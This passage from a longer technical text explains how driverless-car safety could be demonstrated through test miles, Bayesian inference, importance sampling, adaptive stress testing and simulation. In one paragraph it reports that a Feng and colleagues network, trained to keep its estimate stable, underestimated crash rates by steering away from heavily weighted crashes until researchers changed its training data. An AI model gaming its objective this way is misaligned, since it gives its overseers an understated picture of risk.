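where *z*<sub>1</sub> = 1.645 guards against approving a car that is no better than people, and *z*<sub>2</sub> = 0.842 gives the test a statistical power of 80 per cent. Power is the chance that a test detects an improvement that is really there. Without *z*<sub>2</sub> the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but a developer whose car really is 20 per cent safer would then have only an even chance of showing it. Because *A* is squared, small improvements are extremely expensive to demonstrate. For a car that is 5 per cent safer than people, Kalra and Paddock arrive at 215 billion miles.

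They considered even these figures optimistic. The calculation assumes that the human rate is known exactly, although many injuries and crashes go unreported. It also assumes that the rate is constant, but deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The rate is an average for all American roads and vehicles, not for the streets where a driverless taxi would work. It also counts deaths rather than fatal crashes. Because some crashes kill several people, the rate of fatal crashes is a little lower and the required test distance a little longer.

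### Safer cars, larger fleets, commoner harms

The safer a car is, the fewer test miles it needs to show that it is safer than human drivers. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives about 1.8 billion miles for a car that halves the death rate, 580 million for an 80 per cent improvement and 435 million for 90 per cent. The hypothetical fleet would still need two decades to drive 435 million miles. The formula with *A* cannot be used for an 80 per cent improvement. It gives only 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million that even a car that never killed anyone would need. The formula rests on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend for more than 30 expected failures, and a car this safe would be expected to cause less than one death in 177 million miles.

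Test driving could also be shorter if society accepted cars up to 20 per cent worse than human drivers. A car that was really 20 per cent better would then need slightly under 3 billion miles instead of 11 billion. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Kalra and Paddock mention this kind of test but don't work out an example.

Another reply is that 100 cars is an arbitrary number. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to begin mass operation. A fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass operation. Strigini compared the problem with certifying airliners. Regulators know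 from past records that most types have been safe, but at certification they have to decide whether the new type will be an exception. Waymo needed a taxi service in several cities to reach 200 million miles without a human driver, so that record could not have informed the decision to start the service.

The table suggests that developers could test for safety improvements in fewer miles by measuring more common events. If a car reduced reported injuries by 80 per cent, a developer could demonstrate an improvement in about 8 million miles, which is feasible before release. This would be limited evidence about deaths, because the ratio of injuries to deaths comes from human drivers, and software may fail in different situations. For example, a car that never scrapes a bumper in a car park may still not brake for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips on a dark road. Injury rates are even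 weaker evidence for the claim about ranking manoeuvres, since most minor collisions involve no choice about who gets hurt.

### Older results from aircraft software

Engineers had met the same obstacle decades earlier. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. A tester running a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the wait to 114 years.

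They also examined "reliability growth models" as a possible shortcut. As programmers find and remove bugs, the failure rate falls, and these models extend the trend to predict the latest version's rate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 corrections. But the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running to appear, so nobody could find and correct it.

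Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures, and removing one improves the program very little.

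Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. The probability that the software will run for another *t* hours is then

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of another million. Anyone who expects a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must have been almost as confident of them before the test began.

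Ordinary road deaths are more common than the failures in these examples. At 25 mph, human drivers have one death per 3.7 million hours, about 2,700 times the failure rate allowed for Butler and Finelli's aircraft software. A large fleet can eventually drive enough hours to measure such a rate.

### Waiting for 29 dilemma crashes

The overall death rate mainly reflects how well a car avoids crashes. To see how its planner ranks manoeuvres in dilemma crashes, where somebody must bear the risk, testers must count those crashes instead of miles. If the planner chooses wrongly in a share *q* of them, the chance that it gets *n* right in a row is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *q* = 0.1, this chance is 5.2 per cent after 28 crashes and 4.7 per cent after 29. An assessor therefore needs 29 dilemma crashes without a wrong choice to say with 95 per cent confidence that the planner chooses wrongly in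 fewer than 10 per cent of them.

The 10 per cent standard is lenient. Showing that the planner chooses wrongly in fewer than 1 per cent of crashes takes 299 crashes with no wrong choices. If the planner makes one wrong choice, the number of crashes needed to meet the 10 per cent standard rises from 29 to 46.

This illustration assumes that human drivers have 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, that the car has the same rate, and that 1 in 1,000 of those crashes is a dilemma. The car would then meet one fatal dilemma every 83 billion miles on average, and would have to drive about 2.4 trillion miles to meet 29. All drivers in the United States together cover nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the same software would have to do all their driving for about ten months. The hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would need 110,000 years. The assumed rate works out to one dilemma per 3.3 billion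 hours of driving, not far from the failure rate that Butler and Finelli found too low to verify by testing.

The assumed share of dilemmas makes an enormous difference:

| Share of fatal crashes that are dilemmas | Miles per dilemma | Miles for 29 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 830 million | 24 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3 billion | 240 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 830 billion | 24 trillion |

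The exact crash rate matters much less. A rate of 1.0 fatal crashes per 100 million miles instead of 1.2 would raise the required distance from 2.4 trillion miles to 2.9 trillion. Including nonfatal crashes would have a larger effect and reduce the distance. If 1 in 1,000 of all reported crashes were a dilemma, it would take 15 billion miles to encounter 29 dilemmas at the RAND rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

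The true share is hard to determine because a record of what the driver did doesn't show what else the driver could have done. An analyst would have to reconstruct every manoeuvre still possible in the last second and work out whom each would have endangered. The share also depends on how a dilemma is defined. A great many emergency swerves qualify if a slight risk to a belted passenger is enough, but few do if every path must threaten someone's life. A cautious car would avoid many of these situations, which is good for everyone but makes the test even longer.

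Once the 29 crashes have happened, somebody must judge whether the planner chose correctly in each. Kizito Salako and Rabiu Tsoho Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a similar difficulty with a monitor that can overrule a car's planned path. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, that doesn't prove braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and the result depends on how they expect other people to react. Salako and Muhammad also show that a log which counts failures without separating needless interventions from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor uses it cautiously. A log of dilemma crashes would need at least as much detail, including who was at risk on each path.

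Small everyday trade-offs, such as how close a car passes to a cyclist, do appear in ordinary crash statistics, but only when each group is counted separately. If pedestrians made up a fifth of all deaths, a car would have to drive 1.4 billion miles without killing one to show that it was no worse for them than human drivers. Driving 275 million miles without any deaths would support the same claim about deaths overall, but would not settle it for pedestrians.

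### Counting what is known beforehand

By the time a developer tests a driverless car on the road, it has already inspected code, run simulations and tested the brakes. A calculation that uses only the miles driven ignores this evidence, whereas Bayesian statistics can include it. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the road test (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the results. But few assessors can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when the test produces few failures or none, the parts of the prior they made up can determine the conclusion.

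Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and colleagues (2020) ask only for a confidence θ that the car has met an engineering goal, a failure rate of ε or lower, and for a lower bound on the failure rate of any real car. Many priors fit these two statements. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable result, so the final confidence can't depend on a convenient assumption about the rest of the prior.

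For a clean record, the least favourable prior is simple. It puts the good cars exactly at the goal ε and the bad ones only just above the limit *p* that the assessor wants to establish, where clean miles do least to expose them. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the limit are

θ / (1 − θ) × e<sup>(*p* − ε)*n*</sup>.

Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of it. They report the distances for θ = 10 and 90 per cent, and the other rows follow from the same formula:

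| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer than people | Deathless miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as people |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With a prior confidence of 90 per cent, a developer needs to drive only 69 million miles to reach 95 per cent, a quarter of the distance in the RAND calculation. But the driving contributes little, because it only about doubles the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1. If the earlier evidence justified only 50 per cent, the same miles would leave the confidence at 68 per cent. A developer who starts at 95 per cent need not drive at all. This is logically sound, but it would not satisfy anyone who doubted the 95 per cent.

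The dispute then becomes about how to justify a figure like 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. These could work without machine learning, so engineers could verify them by conventional methods. A developer might also appeal to its past successes. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if *n* earlier projects all succeeded, and the observer had no other knowledge, the expected probability of success for the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90 per cent this way, a company would need eight earlier products, all similar to the new one and all known to have met the goal, which no developer of driverless cars is likely to have.

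A strong prior belief that the car is safe also helps little once people have died. With 43 deaths on record, Zhao and colleagues would require 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20 per cent below the human one, compared with 5 billion in the RAND calculation. The assessor's prior belief was that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, which is hard to reconcile with 43 deaths.

An assessor can also apply the method to dilemma crashes. One who is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the planner chooses wrongly in at most 1 per cent of them needs 8 crashes without a wrong choice, instead of 29, to establish the 10 per cent limit. On the assumptions above, test cars would still have to drive about 670 billion miles to encounter 8 such crashes. In practice, confidence that a planner ranks manoeuvres acceptably has to come almost entirely from evidence other than test driving.

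### What an update does to the record

All of these distances assume that the same software drives throughout, in the same conditions. But developers update the software during testing, often because they have found a fault. Although an update usually makes the car safer, Littlewood and Strigini point out that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad the new fault might be. Miles driven before the correction cannot reveal it. The risk is particularly hard to rule out in a network trained end to end, where retraining to improve one manoeuvre can change the others.

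Zhao and colleagues put numbers on this. A car has driven 69 million deathless miles, enough to establish the human rate with the 90 per cent prior, and its developer then releases a new version. The miles needed to make the same claim for that version depend on how sure the assessor is that it's no worse than the old one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further deathless miles needed |
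|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of one per cent requires 19 million miles of driving because the old record does nothing to reduce that doubt. At 80 per cent, the new version needs more miles than the old one needed from scratch, because the old version had a 90 per cent prior, whereas the assessor knows only that the new one is probably no worse. An assessor who could justify a 90 per cent prior afresh for the new version would do better to use it. Regression tests, which rerun old situations to check that nothing has got worse, and simulation before each release can also raise the figure in the left column.

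Moving the car to a new operating area makes earlier test evidence count for less, much as changing the car does. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new area is no more dangerous than the old one, because difficult situations are less common there. Even then, 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old area replace only about 120 in the new one.

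Test driving cannot produce enough dilemma crashes to evaluate any one version of the software. Even if a company had the cars to drive 2.4 trillion miles, it would have replaced the software many times before the 29th crash, and each version would have been in one or two such crashes at most.

### Disengagements

Because crashes are rare, people have looked for a more frequent event to measure during test drives. The usual candidate is the disengagement, when the software hands control to the human test driver or the driver takes over. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, companies had to report disengagements and the records were public, so anyone could calculate the rate per mile and watch it fall. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's figures and recommended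 the models as an aid to planning tests.

However, Zhao and colleagues give several reasons why the rate can mislead anyone deciding whether a car is safe. A nervous driver may take over when the software would have coped, or a driver may take over because the ride is uncomfortable. Sometimes neither driver nor software notices a danger, and if a crash is avoided by luck, nothing is recorded. As the software improves, drivers also trust it more and pay less attention, so they may miss some of the remaining dangers, which makes the rate look better than it should. A company can also improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene. A falling trend doesn't show that the latest update was an improvement either, because the model can't reflect a bad update until the failures begin.

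Disengagements are especially poor evidence of how a car weighs harm, because a good test driver takes over before the software carries out its choice. Developers can use the recording to simulate what the car would have done, as Google did with its early test drives, but the simulation is only as good as its model of the other road users.

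## Simulating rare crashes

Test cars might have to drive trillions of miles to encounter 29 dilemma crashes, but a simulator can stage that many in an afternoon without putting anybody at risk. It can also repeat them after each software update, so the evidence can be kept current. But the developer then has to work out how often such crashes would happen in real traffic and show that the simulated people, sensors and brakes behave like real ones.

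### The cost of random runs

The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo simulation, draws every run at random from a model of ordinary traffic and counts the crashes. If each run has a probability *p* of ending in a crash, the estimate of *p* after *N* runs has a relative error of about

√((1 − *p*) / (*N p*)).

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that estimating a crash probability *p* with a relative error of ε takes roughly 1 / (*p* ε²) runs. For a crash with a probability of one in a million and a relative error of 10 per cent, that is 1 / (0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million runs. About 100 of them would end in a crash, so nearly all the computing time would go to uneventful trips.

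Kalra and Paddock calculated their figure of 8.8 billion miles the same way, with precision depending on the number of crashes observed. Stopping early does not give even a rough answer, because after 100,000 runs there is a 90 per cent chance that no crash has happened, which would make the estimate zero.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a run *x* in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulator. After *n* runs, the estimate is

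*p* ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) × *P*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) / *q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>),

where *I* is 1 for a run that ends in a crash and 0 for any other. The ratio *P*/*q* is the weight of the run.

In an invented example, a pedestrian steps out without looking on 1 in 10,000 trips past a row of parked cars, and the car hits 1 in 100 of those who do, so it crashes on one trip in a million. A tester alters the simulator so that a pedestrian steps out on half of all trips, and the car then crashes on 1 trip in 200. Pedestrians now step out 5,000 times too often, so the tester gives each crash a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Multiplying 1/200 by 0.0002 gives one in a million again, but the tester needs only about 20,000 runs, instead of 100 million, to bring the error down to 10 per cent.

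The estimate is right on average only if *q*(*x*) is above zero for every run that could end in a crash in ordinary traffic. If pedestrians in the tester's simulation always walk, the estimate omits crashes with running children, and the output does not show that they are missing.

Long runs cause a different problem, because a handful of crashes with enormous weights can dominate the average. Simulated drivers make a decision about every tenth of a second, and the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for each decision. If every decision is 1 per cent more likely in ordinary traffic than in the altered simulator, the weight reaches about 21,000 after 1,000 decisions. Early work such as *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) simulated only single manoeuvres. O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a busy highway, including camera images for the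 software to interpret, and produced dangerous events only 2 to 20 times as often as plain sampling did.

### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers often look for examples of failure before they estimate a failure rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains that likelihood matters because an oncoming car can always swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment, so a search for any crash will find many that no driver could have avoided.

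Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. A learning program controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensor readings. It lost a few points for each improbable action and more than 10,000 if a run ended without a collision, with a further penalty for every metre by which the car missed. To score well, the program had to cause a crash through a series of fairly ordinary events, and it found several ways to do so. The driving software ignored anyone not yet in the road, so the program caused crashes by moving pedestrians quickly off the kerb.

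The search finds the most likely crash but does not estimate the crash rate. Suppose the most likely crash has a probability of 1 in a billion, and 10,000 other crashes each have a probability of 1 in 10 billion. The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the probability of the most likely crash alone. Such searches also tend to converge on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a failure may exist even if a search finds none.

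Which crash counts as most likely also depends on how the simulation models pedestrians. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians on average hold their course, regardless of where the car is or whether they have seen it. They left a more realistic model to later work. The crash they found shows a real fault in the driving software, but how likely it is compared with other possible crashes is less certain.

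### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) combined the two ideas, using a learning program to create dangerous situations and importance weights to recover the crash rate in normal driving. The simulated drivers around the test car almost always behave like drivers recorded in Michigan. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. The weight of a run is the product, over all decisions, of the ratio of the natural probability to the probability used in the simulation. Most decisions keep their natural probabilities, so most of the ratios equal 1 and the weight of a long run stays manageable.

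Training such a network is hard because in most moments nothing the other drivers could do would cause a crash, and the network learns nothing from those moments. Feng and colleagues deleted them from the training data and joined the rest, which is what "dense" refers to. In their basic highway experiment, this removed 99.78 per cent of time steps.

Feng and colleagues also found that their network underestimated the crash rate when it generated its own training data. The network scores best when its estimate varies little, and crashes with large weights make the estimate vary a lot, so the network could improve its score by avoiding those crashes. The researchers prevented this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that made a hostile move 1 per cent of the time.

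The table compares the number of tests needed to know the crash rate to within 30 per cent:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

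The real car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove around two Michigan test tracks and reacted to simulated vehicles, so it could collide with them without damage.

To test the method, Feng and colleagues simulated 234 million runs in ordinary traffic and 3.15 million in trained traffic. After weighting, the two sets agreed on the crash rate, the types of crash, the speed differences at impact and the pattern of near misses, within the precision of the estimates. This is good evidence that the weighting works. But both sets used the same model of human drivers, so their agreement does not show that either matches crashes on real roads.

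The track figures need more caution. The figure for ordinary traffic, 25 million laps of a 4-kilometre track, equals 100 million kilometres, so it must have been calculated rather than measured. Feng and colleagues also simplified the traffic model for these tests, because the full one would have required about 10,000 laps even with the speed-up. The higher speed-ups on the tracks are therefore partly due to simpler traffic.

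The study shows how to measure a crash rate quickly, but the other road users were all vehicles, so the software had no pedestrian's or cyclist's risk to weigh against a passenger's.

### From a simulated crash to a real injury

Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error, because the other errors come from what the developer built into the simulator.

O'Kelly and colleagues concede that a simulated crash probability is meaningful only if the developer can estimate how ordinary traffic behaves. In the example with the parked cars, suppose that pedestrians step out on 3 in 10,000 trips, not the 1 in 10,000 the tester assumed. The true crash probability is then three in a million, but the tester reports one in a million with a 10 per cent margin of error. For dilemma crashes, the developer has to know how often two events coincide, such as a pedestrian stepping out when a cyclist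 is alongside, and recorded traffic contains few such coincidences.

A simulator also leaves out whatever nobody thought to include. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that describes a driving scene in six layers, including road layout, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects and weather. Their tests mainly varied road layout and moving vehicles. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) notes that most programs for creating dangerous scenarios generate hostile behaviour but copy the opening scene from recorded drives. The paper's proposed generator also creates the opening scene, which caused more collisions in which the test car was at fault. But the generator learns from data what a plausible scene looks like, so it is unlikely to produce a hazard unlike anything in that data.

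Simulated people may not react as real ones do, and few recordings show what people do in the last second before a car hits them. The default drivers in SUMO, the traffic simulator that Feng and colleagues adapted, are designed never to crash, so the team had to replace them before it could study crashes. In a dilemma crash, which manoeuvre is less harmful can depend on how people react. In the earlier case of the pedestrian and the cyclist, braking gave a total expected harm of 0.12 and swerving 0.13, partly because a swerving car still had a 0.2 chance of hitting the pedestrian. If pedestrians freeze more often than that model assumed, and the chance is really 0.1, swerving gives 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.115 and becomes the less harmful choice.

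Many simulators skip perception and pass the planner the true position of everyone nearby. On the Michigan tracks, the Lincoln received the other vehicles' positions by radio, although it carried cameras, lidar and radar. Developers can use this kind of test to check the planner, but not to discover that a detector misses 44 per cent of children in single photographs. Some simulators could instead render images for the software to interpret, but this helps only if the software makes the same mistakes with them as with real images. IIHS found that reflective strips can stop a car from braking, but a developer who did not already know this would have no reason to build the cause into a simulator.

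Finally, the simulator has to estimate the injury an impact would cause. Feng and colleagues went only as far as calculating the speed difference between the vehicles. Estimating injury also requires an injury curve, such as the one fitted to Tefft's figures. If the planner and the simulator use the same curve, the test cannot expose an error in it. Li and Okhrin, for example, judged their network by the same kind of risk score it was trained to keep low. An evaluator would do better to use an injury model from a different source than the planner's.

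These errors multiply. If the frequency of a scenario could be wrong by a factor of 2, the chance of late detection by 1.5 and the injury risk by 1.3, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of nearly 4, so a 10 per cent sampling error would matter little in comparison.

### Checking the simulator against track and road

To find out how far to trust a simulator, engineers compare it with real driving. They might drive the car towards a dummy on a track, record every position and speed, then rebuild the encounter in the simulator and run the same software. They compare when the car detected the dummy, when it began to brake, what path it took and how fast it was going at the closest point. They have to repeat both the track test and the simulation, because a real car's braking varies from run to run. If they adjust the simulator to match the track results, they need to test it again on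 new encounters.

Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless lorries that builds its own simulator, recommends this kind of matched comparison. It criticises the easier method of checking whether speeds, accelerations and hard braking have similar distributions in simulation and on the road. That method can miss errors. Suppose a real car begins to brake after 1.0 second for adults and 1.4 seconds for children, and the simulated car has the two times swapped. With equal numbers of adults and children, the distributions of braking times are identical, even though the simulator is wrong about every encounter. A matched comparison would expose the error. Waabi has a commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning is sound.

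Road data cover situations that nobody would stage on a track. An engineer can load a recorded near miss into a simulator and let new software drive through it. The replay is valid only while the new software drives as the old software did. If the new software brakes earlier, the recorded cyclist still reacts to the original car's movements, so a model has to simulate the cyclist's response instead. Simulations that put a driverless car into a reconstructed crash involving a human driver have the same problem.

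Both kinds of check are weakest where the results matter most. Engineers can verify that the simulator predicts braking for a dummy at 30 km/h, but they cannot hit a real person to verify its predictions for the final second of a crash. Confidence in simulated dilemma crashes therefore depends on extrapolating from milder events. The UN rules approved in June 2026 require virtual test tools to meet what UN News calls "strict credibility criteria".

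### Learned world models

Since 2025, developers have increasingly built simulators from world models, which are neural networks that learn from recorded driving and other video to generate what the car's sensors would register next, given what the car does. Engineers no longer have to model every street and shadow by hand. *GAIA-2* (2025) presents Wayve's world model as a way to simulate both common and rare driving scenarios. MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely* reports that its successor, GAIA-3, launched in December 2025 with 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), twice as many as GAIA-2.

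In February, Waymo (2026) introduced its own world model, which it said could simulate events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. The model adapts Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera and lidar data. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* quotes Waymo as saying that Genie 3's broad video training lets it explore "situations never directly observed by our fleet". Waymo's software had already driven billions of miles in simulation by then.

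There is little public evidence that simulated rare events are realistic. Waymo calls its simulated environments "hyper-realistic", which is a claim about appearance. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that in early studies, Wayve's GAIA-3 tests closely matched real driving results and cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests to a fifth. Close agreement with real driving would be the right kind of evidence, but these claims come from the developer, and agreement across mostly ordinary driving would be weak evidence that rare events are realistic. A lower rejection rate is useful to engineers, but its value as evidence depends on how accurately tests were accepted or rejected.

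Recent research gives reasons to doubt tests built from generated scenarios. *WM-Cov* (2026) observes that most studies judge a world model by how realistic, coherent and controllable its scenes are, or by how much danger they contain. None of these measures shows whether a set of generated tests covers enough of what could go wrong. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that scenarios can look realistic and still be unsuitable for testing, for instance because no real vehicle could follow the path shown. *SG-CADVLM* (2026) describes a dilemma in which generated scenarios are either too mild to test anything or dangerous in ways that would not happen.

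One response is to keep dangerous behaviour close to the normal driving the generator has learned. *SaFeR* (2026) does this by choosing hostile moves only from those to which its base model gives a high probability. The simulated behaviour resembles human driving to the extent that the base model does. But people often do something unusual just before a crash, so the restriction may exclude some of the behaviour that causes real crashes.

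Simulations of events that no fleet has recorded are harder to validate, because there is no real example to compare them with. A developer can still check parts of such a scene, such as whether a large animal blocks the lidar's view of what is behind it. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Genie 3 builds environments from text prompts. Importance sampling doesn't help with these scenes either, because it requires *P*(*x*), the probability of meeting the scene in real driving, and a prompt doesn't provide it. If the car fails in 3 of 100 generated tornadoes, the engineers have found something to fix, but they can't estimate the crash rate from that result.

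### Calling a choice wrong

A simulator, unlike a road test, can return to the moment before a dilemma crash and run the other manoeuvre. An assessor can then check how well the planner estimates harm by comparing the harm it predicted for each path with the harm that follows in the simulation. The comparison is only as reliable as the simulated reactions and the injury model, but it can reveal badly wrong estimates.

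Simulation cannot settle how the software should rank manoeuvres. A simulator could produce 10,000 versions of the crash with the pedestrian and the cyclist, and record who was hit each time. Suppose the car brakes in all of them, with the probabilities and injury risks as first given. From the same log, an assessor who wants the lowest total harm would report no wrong choices, while one who wants to protect the person at greatest risk would report 10,000.

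To use importance sampling, someone has to define *I*, the function that marks a run as a failure. This is easy for collisions, because the simulator can compute whether two shapes touch. O'Kelly and colleagues ask whether a car is "correct" to run a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry coming up behind it. They answer that it depends partly on individual valuations, and they measure the time to collision instead. That is reasonable for a study of crash rates, but it omits whether the car's choice was correct, which an assessor of dilemma crashes wants to count.

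### Paired tests

The European rules forbid weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. A tester can check for this kind of wrong choice by seeing whether such a characteristic changes the manoeuvre, without deciding which manoeuvre is best.

The tester makes two versions of a simulated dilemma crash. In one, the person on the left looks like a man of 30, and in the other like a man of 70. Everything else stays the same, including height, build, clothing colour, walking speed, position, light and the random numbers that drive the simulation. The test has to start once the danger is unavoidable, because a car may properly take more care around some people before that point. The same software drives through both versions, and the tester compares the paths. The tester can vary apparent sex in the same way.

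Some software varies slightly from run to run, so the tester should run identical pairs to see how often the manoeuvre changes when the scenario does not. The tester should also check which man the car spares when the manoeuvre differs. Suppose it differs in 20 of 1,000 pairs. If the car spares each man in 10 of these, chance is a plausible explanation. If it spares the younger man in 18, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split that uneven only about once in 2,500 such tests. If none of the 1,000 pairs differs, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the manoeuvre would change in fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar pairs.

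Testing random pairs may miss a bias that appears only in close decisions. Lee and colleagues extended adaptive stress testing to compare two aircraft systems by searching for situations in which one fails and the other does not. A tester could adapt this method to search for scenes in which the same car treats two people differently. This would find a rare bias faster, but it would not measure how often the bias matters in traffic.

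Children are harder to test because making a pedestrian look six years old also makes her smaller, which changes how early the sensors detect her and how badly a collision would injure her. A tester could compare a child with an equally small adult, but the software's training data may include very few such adults. For the pairs to test the whole system, the simulator must generate sensor data for the software to interpret. If it only sends the planner "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", the planner receives the same input in both versions and passes the test automatically. But if the simulator generates images, a flaw in how it draws older faces could produce a difference that would not occur on a real street.

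Once the tester has ruled out such flaws, a consistent difference is strong evidence that the software responds to something it should ignore, though it does not explain why. If the test finds no difference, the result applies only to the characteristics, scenes and software version tested, and it does not show whether the manoeuvre was acceptable. A car that always hit the pedestrian to save its passengers from a bruise would pass every paired test because it treats all pedestrians alike, but it would violate the European clause on protecting people outside the vehicle.

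## Comparison with a model human driver

A simulator can record that a car hit somebody, but not whether the car should have avoided the collision. Developers and regulators often judge that by asking what a good human driver would have done in the same conflict. To get a repeatable answer, they use a reference driver, which is a mathematical model of a human driver. The ADS must match or beat the model's result.

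Engineers reconstruct a real conflict in simulation from police reports, photographs, witness statements and recorded vehicle data. They run the simulation once with the ADS in place of one driver and again with the reference driver in the same place, then compare the outcomes.

### Seventy-two fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo tried the first half of this method on crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where it runs a taxi service. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in the city between 2008 and 2017 and obtained usable records for 91. An outside engineering firm reconstructed those 91 without knowing who had commissioned the work or why. Excluding roads with speed limits above 45 mph and drivers the software could not replace, such as motorcyclists, left 72 crashes.

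In the study, the initiator is the road user who made the first surprising move, and the responder is the one who had to react. Waymo's software took the place of each of the 91 eligible drivers in turn. It approached the scene at its own usual speed, and the engineers adjusted the timing so that it still met the other party. They ran every case five times and counted the worst result.

| Role taken by the software | Simulations | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | Unchanged |
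|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle ran into the car from behind. In the four less severe ones, someone turned left across the car's path, and the benefit varied widely. In one, the car's impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the risk of serious injury from 11 per cent to 0.7. In another, involving a motorcyclist, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48 per cent to 37. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reported publicly that the software had avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which another vehicle struck the car from behind. That is accurate, but "mitigated" covers both a 26 mph reduction in impact speed and an 8 mph one.

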